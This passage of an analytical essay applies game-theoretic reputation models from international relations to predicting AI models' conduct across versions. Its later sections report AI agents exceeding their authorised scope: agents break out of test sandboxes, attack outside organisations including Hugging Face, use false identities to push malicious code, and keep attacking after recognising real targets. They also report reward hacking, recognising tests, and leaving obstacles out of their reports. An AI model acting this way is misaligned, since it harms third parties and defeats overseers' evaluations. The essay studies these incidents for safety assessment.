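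### An irresolute state that fights

The best-known models of imitation concern the opposite case, in which a weak actor pretends to be strong. They started from the economist Reinhard Selten's puzzle about a chain store with branches in many towns. In each town in turn, a rival decides whether to open a shop. If it does, the chain can either share the market or start a price war, which hurts both firms. It seems obvious that the chain should fight the first few rivals to frighten off the rest.

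Selten showed that this reasoning fails if everyone knows what the chain stands to gain and lose. The chain will not fight the last rival, since there are no later rivals to deter. Everyone knows this, so fighting the second-last rival would deter no one, and the chain shares that market too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first, so every rival opens a shop.

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, found that a small doubt about the chain's preferences is enough to overturn this result. In their model, rivals think the chain might be "strong", meaning that it prefers fighting to sharing a market. A weak chain gets 0 from sharing, loses 1 by fighting, and gains more than 1 if a rival stays away. A rival gains 0.5 if the chain shares and loses 0.5 if it fights. With these payoffs, even rivals who see only a one-in-a-thousand chance that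 the chain is strong stay away as long as more than ten towns remain, because a weak chain would fight to keep them unsure whether it is strong.

The model also shows that a fight's value as evidence depends on how many towns remain. Suppose the rivals initially put the probability that the chain is strong at 0.10. While at least five towns remain, both types would fight any rival, so a fight would have a likelihood ratio of 1 and the other rivals would learn nothing from it. When three towns remain, a strong chain still fights but a weak one fights only a third of the time. A fight then has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of strength and raises the probability to 0.25. If the chain shares the market, the rivals know that it is weak and it can no longer deter them.

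An adversary's conduct reveals more about its disposition when it is impatient. Kreps and Wilson find that a weak chain gives way to the first rival if it cares little enough about future profits. Similarly, an expansionist with poor prospects seizes the post at once.

Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reached similar results with a different kind of doubt. In their model, a firm's rivals suspect that it may simply be following a rule, such as always fighting. Without any such doubt, they write, past behaviour is "utterly irrelevant" to forecasting, even if the firm has fought every rival so far. They also find that as the doubt approaches zero, price wars become vanishingly rare, but fear of them still keeps rivals out. A state's reputation could likewise deter challenges so well that later observers would have almost no conduct to examine.

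Applied to states, these models reverse the earlier conclusion that firmness reveals more about resolve than retreat does, because an irresolute state can gain by fighting to appear resolute. An expansionist state gains by looking harmless, so observers should distrust restraint when judging a state's aims. In general, they should discount any act that a state would fake to hide irresolution or expansionist aims.

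The models probably exaggerate how much a single retreat reveals. In them, a strong chain store likes price wars and so never gives way. But no state enjoys every war, and even a resolute one may withdraw from a hopeless position. The models also assume that the actor knows how others will interpret each act and plans accordingly. That is a strong assumption about a government whose ministers disagree, though less so about a leader like Hitler or Stalin, who decided most things himself.

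### Why a false reputation wears out

An actor may not be able to keep up a pretence for ever. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) prove in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* that an actor whose conduct others observe imperfectly cannot permanently keep a reputation for behaviour it would have no reason to continue if everyone knew its type.

An expansionist state may pose as a peaceful one. Its neighbour hears of incidents on the frontier but cannot tell whether the state ordered them or a patrol got lost. If the expansionist always behaved well, the neighbour would expect good behaviour from either type of state and would treat every incident as an accident. The expansionist could then order an occasional incident without arousing suspicion, so it would. Cripps and colleagues show that many small lapses of this kind eventually reveal the actor's type.

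If the neighbour could see everything, an expansionist could keep up its pretence indefinitely. It would have a strong reason never to order an incident, because a single one would expose it and end the benefits of its good name. Imperfect observation makes each lapse safer, so the lapses accumulate.

Identifying a disguised expansionist can take a long time. Suppose accidents cause an incident in 10 per cent of months, and a disguised expansionist raises this to 15 per cent. Over ten years the neighbour would expect 18 incidents from an expansionist and 12 from a security-seeker. If 18 occur, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the state is an expansionist from 0.30 to 0.65. After twenty years at the same rate, it reaches 0.89. The neighbour also has to know how often accidents alone would cause incidents. If it guesses 15 per cent, it will learn nothing, because it will expect the same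 number of incidents from either kind of state.

These figures assume that the state's aims stay the same for twenty years, which few governments would take for granted. Cripps and colleagues suggest that a theory of lasting reputations needs a continuing source of doubt about the actor's type, such as a chance that the type changes. Observers then never finish learning about the actor, so its reputation can still have effects in the long run.

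### When resolve changes between disputes

Sartori builds such a change into a model of two disputes. A state is either resolute or irresolute in the first dispute, and it stays that way in the second with a probability she calls persistence. In each dispute, a challenger proposes how to divide something valuable, and the state accepts or fights.

Suppose a dispute is worth 100, and war is worth 20 to an irresolute state, 76 to a resolute one and nothing to the challenger. In the second dispute, the challenger can offer 76, which either type accepts, and keep 24. It can also offer 20, which an irresolute state accepts, leaving the challenger 80, but a resolute state rejects and goes to war. The low offer is better unless the challenger thinks the probability that the state is resolute is above 0.7.

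If the state fought in the first dispute, and only a resolute state would have fought, the probability that it is still resolute equals the persistence. With a persistence of 0.6, the state's record doesn't change the challenger's low offer. With 0.8, the challenger offers 76 instead.

Sartori finds that beyond this threshold, greater persistence makes reputations less likely to form. The first dispute reveals the state's type only if an irresolute state accepts an offer that a resolute one would refuse. An irresolute state that accepts can't pass as resolute in the next dispute. The more it expects to be irresolute again, the more it would gain from that pretence, and the more the challenger has to offer to get it to accept. If the state values the second dispute at nine tenths of the first, the offer has to be about 60 when persistence is 0.8 and about 68 when it is 0.95. At some point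 the challenger prefers to make an offer that both types would accept, and so learns nothing from the reply.

A lasting disposition makes a state's past conduct more relevant to predicting its behaviour, but it also gives an irresolute state more reason to hide its irresolution. In Sartori's model, reputations form most easily when resolve is moderately persistent.

A state's conduct also reveals less about its resolve when it expects a far more serious dispute later, because a reputation may then be so valuable that even an irresolute state would fight for one now. Sartori argues that if American leaders were anticipating crises in Europe when they fought in Korea, their firmness there was unlikely to earn the reputation they wanted. If the later dispute comes as a surprise, however, the earlier conduct was more candid and can still affect that dispute.

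Even resolute states have a reason to fight for their reputations, because they may be less resolute next time. Sartori suggests this may help explain China's shelling of Taiwan's offshore islands in 1954, when Mao thought international trends were moving against him. An observer should therefore be careful about taking firmness as a sign of more to come, since a state may stand firm because it expects its position to weaken.

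The model also implies that reputations form more easily between states that expect to meet again, because the challenger can use what it learns. This agrees with much of the historical research, but Sartori acknowledges that she knew those findings beforehand, so they cannot count as a test. Her paper is an unpublished draft. Baser has since published *Reputations and Change in International Relations* (2024), a formal theory of long-run reputations when a state's resolve can change without its audience knowing.

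If resolve changes, old conduct should count for less. If a state has a 0.8 probability of keeping its disposition, resolute or irresolute, from one dispute to the next, an observer who was certain that it was resolute in one dispute should, without new information, put the probability at 0.80 for the next, 0.68 for the one after and 0.61 for the third. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo assumed a comparable decline when they gradually reduced the weight of each retreat over ten years. The right rate depends on the state, because a disposition may last for decades under a dictator who stays in power but can change abruptly with an election.

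### Which acts to count

An observer who wants to predict an adversary's conduct from its character should first ask whether the adversary would see the old and new situations as alike. Britain would not have seen Suez and the Falklands that way. The observer should also ask whether the types of adversary it is trying to tell apart had reason to act differently at the time. By that test, Khrushchev's denunciation of Stalin was better evidence of Soviet character than the troop cut of 1956.

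The observer must have seen enough of the conduct, and of the pressures behind it, to know how often an innocent state would have produced the same record. The disposition must also have lasted. If the observer wants only to forecast conduct, not to judge character, it is enough for the old circumstances to persist.

Few acts will pass all these tests, and governments may be reluctant to discard most of a long file. But if closely parallel acts correlate with one another at 0.6, two of them together predict the next with a correlation of 0.67, which is higher than any number of assorted acts that correlate at 0.3 can achieve.

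## Whether an AI model's record predicts its later conduct and its successors'

In some ways an AI model is easier to judge than a state. Researchers can put it in the same situation hundreds of times, change one detail and run it again, and keep a complete log of what it did. But developers release new models every few months, and their customers can change much of the software around a model, so a long and careful record may describe a system that nobody runs any more.

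### What the record belongs to

An AI agent has several parts. The developer trains the model, which then stays the same until the developer retrains it. The harness is the software that gives the model tools and memory and lets it act. The operator, whoever runs the agent, writes its instructions and decides what it can access. The developer may also add filters that block dangerous activity. An agent's reputation, like a country's, could belong to any of these parts.

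Any of these parts can change while the model's name stays the same. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) tested the OpenAI model for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) with the model's anti-hacking filters switched off. OpenAI's ordinary customers get the model with those filters on, so they and the testers used two different systems, both called GPT-6 Astra.

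Instructions can also make one model seem like several. Brennan and Cheong (2026), in *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents*, built 17 characters on one model with the same tools, memory and interface, varying only their written descriptions. They asked a sceptical character and an earnest one what to do about a coworker who takes credit for the user's work. Both recommended a calm, direct conversation and suggested nearly the same wording for it, though the sceptical one also advised collecting evidence before going to a manager. All 17 answered factual questions correctly, but in very different tones. The results are preliminary, but they suggest that users are mostly judging the instructions when they like an agent's manner and the model when they like its advice.

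Kelley's comparisons help locate the source of bad behaviour. If a model misbehaves in every harness, the model is the most likely cause. If every model misbehaves in one harness, the cause is probably the harness. If the misbehaviour occurs with only one operator, an investigator should look at that operator's instructions and at what the agent could access. If successive versions of a developer's models misbehave in the same way, the cause may be how the developer trains them. Only this last gives a clear reason to expect the next model to behave like the present one.

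Model names are a poor guide to shared training. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol before GPT-6 Astra, and later released GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra together. A customer cannot tell from the names whether the newer Sol has more in common with the older Sol or with either Astra.

### Taking a new name

An agent can also escape a bad record by changing its name, which a state with fixed borders can hardly do. In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra tried to get malicious code into volunteer-maintained open-source software by opening accounts under false identities and asking the maintainers to accept its changes. According to Souly and colleagues, it sometimes tried again under a new identity, and sometimes submitted harmless changes before the malicious one. In one excerpt from its reasoning, it noted that its reputation was now bad and considered using a new identity.

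If 100 honest newcomers and 5 attackers approach a software project each month, and each attacker opens ten accounts, attackers are less than 5 per cent of the newcomers but control a third of the new accounts (50 of 150). A maintainer should therefore be much warier of an account with no history than if each attacker had only one, which is hard on the honest newcomers. If an identity check limited everyone to one account, attackers would control 5 of 105.

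A few harmless contributions are only slightly reassuring, because a patient attacker would make them too, just as an expansionist can act peacefully while it waits. An AI agent can also build up such a record under dozens of names at once.

### Working style across tasks

Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) conducted the largest study of whether models have lasting traits, *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*. They collected 345,667 recorded runs by 80 models in 50 harnesses, from 21 public benchmarks covering 12 kinds of task, such as programming, web browsing and customer dialogue. From these they analysed a sample of 27,803, with at most 30 from any combination of model, task and harness.

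Zhao and colleagues calculated 318 features for each run. Of these, 211 describe what the agent did, such as how often it planned and what it did after planning, and are based on labels that a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, gave each step. The other 107 come from a program that counts kinds of words. They then estimated how much each task and harness raises or lowers a feature regardless of which model is running, and subtracted those amounts.

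Each feature had to pass three tests.

| Test | What it excludes | Threshold | Features left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability within a task | Features that depend on a few unusual runs | 0.7 | 179 |
| Consistency across tasks | Features that separate models on some tasks only | 0.3 | 118 |
| Difference between models | Features on which models barely differ | 0.10 | 79 |

For the first test, they split each model's runs on a task into two random halves and correlated the averages of the halves. They corrected the result upwards because each average used only half the runs, so a score of 0.7 requires an uncorrected correlation of about 0.54. For the second, they correlated the models' averages on each pair of tasks. They chose 0.3 because correlations in research on human personality rarely exceed it.

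The third test measures how much of the variation between runs comes from which model produced them. Its threshold is low enough that a feature can pass even if 90 per cent of the variation is between runs of the same model. By the arithmetic that applied to Mischel and Epstein's dispute, even an endless record of such a feature would correlate with the next run at only 0.32. The best of the 31 behavioural features that passed scored 0.36, which gives a correlation of 0.60. A model's traits may therefore be real and still be of little use in predicting what it will do on a particular occasion.

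The 79 surviving features fall into six groups, which Zhao and colleagues treat as traits. The table gives each trait's correlation with a model's release date and with its success at the tasks.

| Trait | Conduct of a high-scoring model | Release date | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planful | States its next move at almost every step | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Deliberate | Analyses what it has just seen before acting | −0.24 | 0.06 |
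| Talkative | Writes full sentences, not terse notes | −0.36 | 0.00 |
| Responsible | Writes "we", "you", "please" and "thanks" | −0.68 | −0.31 |
| Energetic | Narrates its own checking, with cheerful interjections | −0.53 | −0.20 |
| Absolutist | Uses words such as "never" and "always" | −0.06 | −0.11 |

All six traits concern working style, not hostility or honesty. "Responsible" is a poor label for a trait that measures collaborative language, since a model can say "please" while misleading the user. We can also know that a model plans thoroughly without knowing what it is planning, just as a foreign ministry can know that its neighbour's general staff writes thorough plans without knowing whether the neighbour wants its land.

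The labels on the agents' actions are also shaky. A person and the labelling model, GPT-OSS-120B, both labelled 56 steps, and their agreement was 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. If the labelling model makes the same mistakes everywhere, differences between models could still be stable, but "planful" might be the wrong word for what differs. The four traits based on word counts avoid this problem.

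### Drift between generations

Release date accounts for about 46 per cent of the variation between models in collaborative language (a correlation of −0.68) and about 18 per cent of the variation in planfulness. Zhao and colleagues suggest that developers now train models to carry out long tasks, which rewards terse execution over conversation. This is plausible, but the correlations pool many developers and cannot establish what caused the change.

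Anthropic's Claude models show how far a model family (a developer's successive models under one name) can drift. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had one of the two highest scores for collaborative language, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 had some of the lowest. The Claude models from 4.0 to 4.5 were among the most energetic, and Opus 4.8 was among the least. How one Claude model sounded was often a good guide to the next model, but a very poor guide to models several releases later.

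Some similarities between a developer's models last longer. Almost every OpenAI model was less planful than average, and GPT-5.1, o3 and o4-mini were the least planful. A forecaster would probably do best to start from the previous model in the family and adjust for the general trend. But there is no reason to assume that willingness to deceive or attack drifts at the same rate as the use of "please", or in the same direction as it does in other developers' models.

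### Asking the model, or watching the others

People could learn how a new model will behave by asking it, if its answers were accurate. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models can predict their own conduct on nine evaluations, which covered, among other things, lying under pressure, reward hacking (gaming the measure of success) and giving way to a user who is wrong. They tested twelve model configurations from six developers, with some models included twice, once with step-by-step reasoning and once without.

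Each evaluation covers many situations. The evaluation on giving way measures how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, and each situation is an academic subject. Blandfort and Pawar predicted these rates in several ways and correlated their predictions with the actual rates.

| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with conduct |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
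| The model's answer after reading its own record in other situations | 0.19 |
| The model's answer after reading the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| An outside model's answer after reading the first model's record | 0.28 |
| The model's answer about AI agents in general, after reading the test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after reading the test questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured conduct in the same situation | 0.53 |

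A model's answers about itself predicted its conduct less well than other models' answers about themselves did. A model's self-description is mostly a general account of how AI assistants behave, skewed in its own favour. Models estimated their own rate of harmful behaviour at about 15 percentage points below that of AI agents in general.

The last row bears more directly on records. Other models' behavior in the same situation predicted this model's behavior better than its own past behavior in different situations did. Kelley calls evidence of how others act in the same situation consensus information. In the territorial disputes, too, a closely similar case was a better guide than a long record.

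The other models' conduct predicts the target model's better for some behaviours than for others. The correlation was 0.89 for reward hacking, 0.73 for lying under pressure, and −0.09 for whether an agent with tools broke its operator's policies. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that in the evaluations where models differ most, about 97 per cent of the reliably measurable variation is specific to the model, compared with 4 per cent for capability. In those evaluations, an observer has little choice but to test the model itself.

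A high correlation can also hide a large difference in rates. If one model lies in 2, 4 and 6 per cent of runs in three situations and its successor lies in 20, 40 and 60 per cent, their rates correlate perfectly, but the successor lies ten times as often. An evaluator could use the older model's record to predict which situations would produce the most lies, but not how many there would be.

Blandfort and Pawar also trained a model on records of its own behaviour. The model became better at narrow predictions about itself, but the training changed its behaviour, so its predictions partly described how it had behaved before the training.

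### Forecasts from a single chain of reasoning

Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) trained another model to read one such chain and forecast what the model that wrote it would do on related questions. They mainly studied OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small model whose training data is public.

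The trained forecaster predicted how likely the model was to repeat its answer and how much the answer depended on each part of the question. The researchers measured the first by running each question ten times. If seven runs gave the same answer, the correct forecast for each of those seven was 0.67, because six of the other nine runs matched it. They measured the second by deleting one part of the question at a time and running it again. The trained forecaster was more accurate on both than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, two much larger models that simply read the reasoning, and it used less than a ten-thousandth of their computing power.

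The forecaster also worked on new variants within a family of datasets without further training. Those variants were sets of test questions, so the result doesn't show whether a forecaster trained on one version of a model would work on the next. Levy and colleagues built each forecaster from a copy of the model it was to predict and found that this was necessary for good results, so a new version would probably need a new forecaster. Their method also predicts how consistently a model behaves, not whether its behavior is harmful, so a model that would reliably attack a stranger's computer would score as highly consistent.

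### GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

AISI's test, whose results were published on 28 September 2026, allows a more direct comparison between a model and its successor. AISI gave OpenAI's models the same simulated cybersecurity challenges and counted how often each one attacked outsiders without being asked to.

Souly and colleagues used a language model to write 100 scenarios in which an agent had to break into a particular machine. The agent's instructions listed certain internal networks as in scope, and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Most runs began with a summary of many hours of failed attempts, as if the agent had already made them. Another model, usually Claude Opus 5, simulated the response to every command, so nothing reached a real computer. Each scenario ran five times, for up to 200 turns, with OpenAI's filters off.

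Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that an agent running a pre-release GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside software project in 29.2 per cent of runs. The rate was 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the earlier GPT-5.5, which faced fewer scenarios.

AISI included ten scenarios because they most often led Astra to attack in early testing, but this raises its overall rate only slightly. Astra attacked in 26 of 50 runs on those ten. If they make up a tenth of all the scenarios, its rate on the other 90 would still be about 27 per cent.

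Someone who knew only the earlier models' results would have expected Astra to attack far less often than it did. If Astra had behaved like Sol, it would have attacked in about 6 per cent of runs. If the rate had risen by the same amount again, it would have attacked in about 13 per cent. The earlier results correctly suggested an increase, but Astra's actual rate was more than double the higher forecast. GPT-5.5's record of no attacks was also limited reassurance, since even 100 runs without an attack would be consistent with a true rate of up to 3 per cent.

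Some of Astra's conduct had no precedent. In the ten selected scenarios, it asked the operator for permission to do something specific in 82 per cent of runs. The reply was always the same automatic message to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44 per cent of runs Astra treated this as permission. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked, so an operator could not have learned from their records that an automatic reply would matter.

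Changing the instructions made as much difference as changing the model. When AISI added one sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, Astra's attacks in the selected scenarios fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. An operator who treated the first figure as a measure of Astra's disposition would have misjudged how it behaves under slightly clearer instructions. But Astra still attacked in 8 per cent of runs with the added sentence, which is too often to be considered safe, and it sometimes attacked after its own reasoning had classed the target as out of scope.

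### Willingness, ability and the feeling of being tested

The rise from 6 to 29 per cent could come from greater ability. An agent had to open an account before it could deliver the code, and runs often ended with the agent failing to get past the simulated checks that keep software out. Suppose both models set out to attack in 40 per cent of runs, but Sol delivered the code in 16 per cent of those attempts and Astra in 73 per cent. That would produce the published rates even though both models were equally willing to attack.

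Astra is certainly better at hacking than Sol. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a later AISI test on a well-defended simulated company network. Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed. In Press's terms, the new model has more power. A developer forecasting a successor's conduct should therefore count the old model's failed attempts as well as its successes, because the next version may succeed where the old one failed.

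Astra may also have attacked more because it suspected a simulation. It mentioned this suspicion in its reasoning more often than the earlier models did, and sometimes gave it as a justification. Souly and colleagues think the suspicion may explain part of the increase but doubt that it excuses the behaviour. Astra also attacked targets that it had earlier described as probably real. In one case, its evidence of fakery was the mistaken claim that a string had 63 characters instead of the required 64.

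### OpenAI's tests pointed the other way

In OpenAI's own tests, Astra behaved better than Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes the company's launch claim that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says Astra was also significantly less likely to take destructive or unauthorised actions in realistic browsing and office work.

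*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI trained away the failures it knew about and left the underlying problem, and that other explanations are difficult to find. It notes that Astra improved most over Sol on a honeypot, a test that tempts a model to misbehave, where the rate of misbehaviour fell from 55.4 per cent to zero. In realistic work settings, the rate fell only by a factor of two or three. In simulated coding work, serious misbehaviour was about half as common in Astra as in Sol, and minor misbehaviour was about equally common.

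That is too strong, since a model could improve everywhere but improve most where the temptation is most obvious. But the argument does give a reason to be suspicious of a perfect score on a familiar test. If a developer has trained a model on situations like the test, a sound model and one that has only learned to handle those situations will both pass, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. OpenAI accepted part of this in the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Six days after publication, it added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", and clarified which tests it had built after training and how the honeypot related to training.

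A model's worst known failures may be the least useful part of its record for predicting how its successor will behave, because the developer has tried hardest to remove them. States seldom face this problem when judging an adversary. Germany's ministers, for example, went through no comparable retraining between the Tangier crisis of 1905 and the Agadir crisis of 1911.

AISI instead based its scenarios on recent cases of models attacking outsiders during tests, then varied the details. In the passages that Help Net Security quotes, the institute concludes that earlier incidents are valuable for assessing a model, but that a full assessment also requires finding failures that no earlier model has shown.

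### The versions after GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI cancelled the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and accurately reporting its work. GPT-6 Astra's record in AISI's test was a better warning of these problems than the perfect score it received at launch for staying on target. OpenAI may also have raised its standard after the summer's incidents, in which case the two versions could have been very similar.

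By December OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that both performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether a model acts as intended, especially in work as an agent. The older model's scores therefore predicted its successors' scores well on the same kind of test over a short interval. But they did not predict that both new models would be more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports.

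OpenAI also found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra could tell when it was being tested, so models with equal scores may still behave differently outside tests. Suppose a safe model passes a test 95 per cent of the time and an unsafe one passes 50 per cent. The safe model is then 1.9 times as likely to pass. If the unsafe model recognises the test in 80 per cent of runs and then behaves like the safe one, it passes 86 per cent of the time, and the ratio falls to 1.1. Even a long run of passes would add little evidence of safety if the unsafe model had learned to recognise every test of that kind.

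## Whether AI agents' intrusions in 2026 came from the models or from the tests

AISI's simulated test of GPT-6 Astra followed a series of real intrusions. Between April and July 2026, AI agents taking hacking tests went beyond their assigned targets and attacked outside companies and individuals. The organisations involved had to decide how much to blame the models and how much to blame the tests. Their records, which included the agents' written reasoning, were much better than those any foreign ministry has of a rival, but the organisations did not all agree.

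### Three sets of intrusions

The largest intrusion happened during ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into a program using one specified weakness. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents at once and meant to keep them isolated from the internet and from each other. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents began exchanging messages. About 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and got into parts of its live systems in mid-July. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased internal model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

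OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations over six runs. Claude's task was to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's network. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a contractor.

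AISI found the third set in its own tests. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs in late July. In the most serious case, an agent running Claude Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to vouch for it. The project's maintainer rejected the code. On the day AISI published its findings, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that a second independent tester had found cases involving OpenAI and Anthropic models.

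| | OpenAI's test | Anthropic's tests | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models involved | An internal model and GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model | Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Internet access | Blocked, but agents broke through | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Limits in the instructions | Use only the specified weakness | None on where to search | No ban on approaching outsiders |
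| Extent | About 700 agents out of tens of thousands | 6 of 141,006 runs | 10 of 122 runs |

In all three, the testers had switched off the models' usual safety filters, because they wanted to measure what the models could do.

### Who blamed the tests and who blamed the models

Anthropic mainly blamed the tests. It judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where alignment means how well a model's conduct matches its developer's intentions. The Claude models had been told to attack a target and told that everything within reach was simulated, so Anthropic thought it was arguably reasonable for them to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

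OpenAI attributed the intrusions to both the models and the tests. Its technical report lists three unusual circumstances: impossible tasks, very long runs, and messages from other agents that drew each agent away from its own task. But OpenAI found that training had rewarded similar conduct, and according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI* article, the company concluded that the intrusions were a failure of alignment as much as of security.

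AISI's explanation is also mixed. Some of its agents received a faulty prompt that led them to believe they could not succeed without going out of bounds. AISI had not told them to leave outsiders alone, because it thought this unnecessary for models trained to behave well. But in some runs, agents with correct instructions also went out of bounds, so AISI concludes that the faulty prompt does not fully explain the behaviour.

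Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack on the company, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He described it as exploring what it could do, fairly cautiously. This differs from what Mercer would expect, which is that the victim of such an unwelcome act would blame the attacker's character.

However, his remark is about the agents' aims, and a harmless aim is only partly reassuring. The agents were trying to pass a test, and were ready to break into an unrelated company to do so. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) calls this "genie behavior", which suggests a wish granted in a way the wisher never intended. Observers have to judge an actor's aims separately from what it will do to achieve them, as they do with states.

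The developers' explanations also deserve some skepticism, because a company has a reason to blame the test rather than the model. It can correct a faulty test within days, whereas a fault in its model may affect everything it sells. OpenAI's admission that its training contributed is therefore more persuasive. Anthropic's preferred explanation suits its interests, but the company also published the evidence that fits that explanation least well, about what its models did after they saw signs that their targets were real.

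### Kelley's three questions

Kelley's first question is whether other actors do the same thing in the same situation. Models from two developers attacked outsiders in tests run by several organisations, so a single careless tester or a peculiarity of one model can't be the whole explanation. The tests had much in common, including difficult hacking tasks, disabled filters and some route to the outside world. But the models may also have had similar training. OpenAI writes that reward hacking occurs in all current frontier models. An observer can reasonably attribute a response to the situation when people with different upbringings share it, but a response shared by similarly trained models could come from either the situation or the training.

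The number of agents in the Hugging Face attack is even less informative about this. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack joined in. Nearly all of them were copies of one model, so the figure mostly shows how consistently that model responded. The same rate among 533 different people would suggest overwhelming pressure from the situation. At least one agent recognised the activity as malicious and declined to take part.

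The second question is whether the actor behaves this way only in that situation. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22 per cent) that no model had ever solved. OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board came from this group, so a task in the group was about 47 times as likely to come up as one outside it. The difference may arise partly because agents spend longer on tasks they cannot solve, which gives them more time to find the board. It is still strong evidence that facing a task they could not solve made agents much more likely to misbehave.

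Agents can also face unsolvable tasks outside hacking tests. In May, during training, one of OpenAI's agents had to complete a spreadsheet using linked documents that it could not open. It tried to break into the software that stood between it and the internet. An office worker's AI assistant might also encounter a dead link, so users can have reason to worry even when an agent's situation causes its behavior.

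Anthropic's incidents provide a small comparison for the third question, whether the conduct recurs. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that it was attacking a real company, and it carried on every time. In two of them, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet and noted that its plan would be wrong if so, but persuaded itself otherwise. Anthropic's newest model, which was for internal research only, stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

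Anthropic says this is consistent with newer models behaving better, but warns that the incidents were not a controlled comparison. The warning is justified, because even if Opus 4.7 and the newest model were equally likely to stop on recognising a real target, there would be a one-in-five chance that the only one of their five runs to stop was the newest model's.

Opus 4.7's good record on another test did not predict its conduct in Anthropic's incidents. AISI had found that Claude Mythos Preview continued sabotage about twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6, while Opus 4.7 did not appear to share this tendency. But in Anthropic's incidents, Opus 4.7 was the only model that kept attacking after recognising that the target was real. This supports the earlier finding that conduct in one kind of situation is often a poor guide to conduct in another.

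### The 122 runs

AISI's test offers a better comparison because several models attempted the same challenges. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The models had fairly similar numbers of runs, so run counts are unlikely to explain the gap. Mythos 5's actions occurred in nine runs and Sol's in one.

| | Runs | Unsanctioned actions | Affected runs | Share of runs affected |
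|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 17 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 2 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

If Mythos 5 and Sol were equally prone to such conduct and the runs were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in fifty. This seems to be good evidence that the models differ.

But the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with reusable accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. AISI says the 19 actions came mainly from one sustained line of activity by a single Mythos 5 agent. Suppose only three of the nine Mythos 5 runs had gone out of bounds unaided and the other six had used what that agent left behind. The comparison would then be 3 of 43 against 1 of 35, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

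The comparison also assumes that the two models received the faulty prompt about equally often. If Mythos 5 received it more often, some of the difference came from the test.

Mythos 5 was probably more prone than Sol to this conduct under AISI's conditions, but perhaps not seven times as prone. Even that ranking might not hold under other conditions. Sol agents joined the attack on Hugging Face in OpenAI's test, but the 5 per cent figure is only their share of the attackers. To judge how readily they joined, one would need to know how many Sol agents OpenAI had launched.

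### How the tendency developed

OpenAI could also review the training of the model that led the attack. No foreign ministry has a comparable record of how a rival developed its disposition.

The training records support the view that the intrusions came from the models. OpenAI found that as training went on, agents increasingly probed parts of the computer system they had no permission to touch. Agents did not message each other more often overall, but serious cases, such as sharing data they should have kept to themselves, increased sharply. In one exercise, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program without seeing it found a way to copy the hidden original, and the training process rewarded it for a perfect answer.

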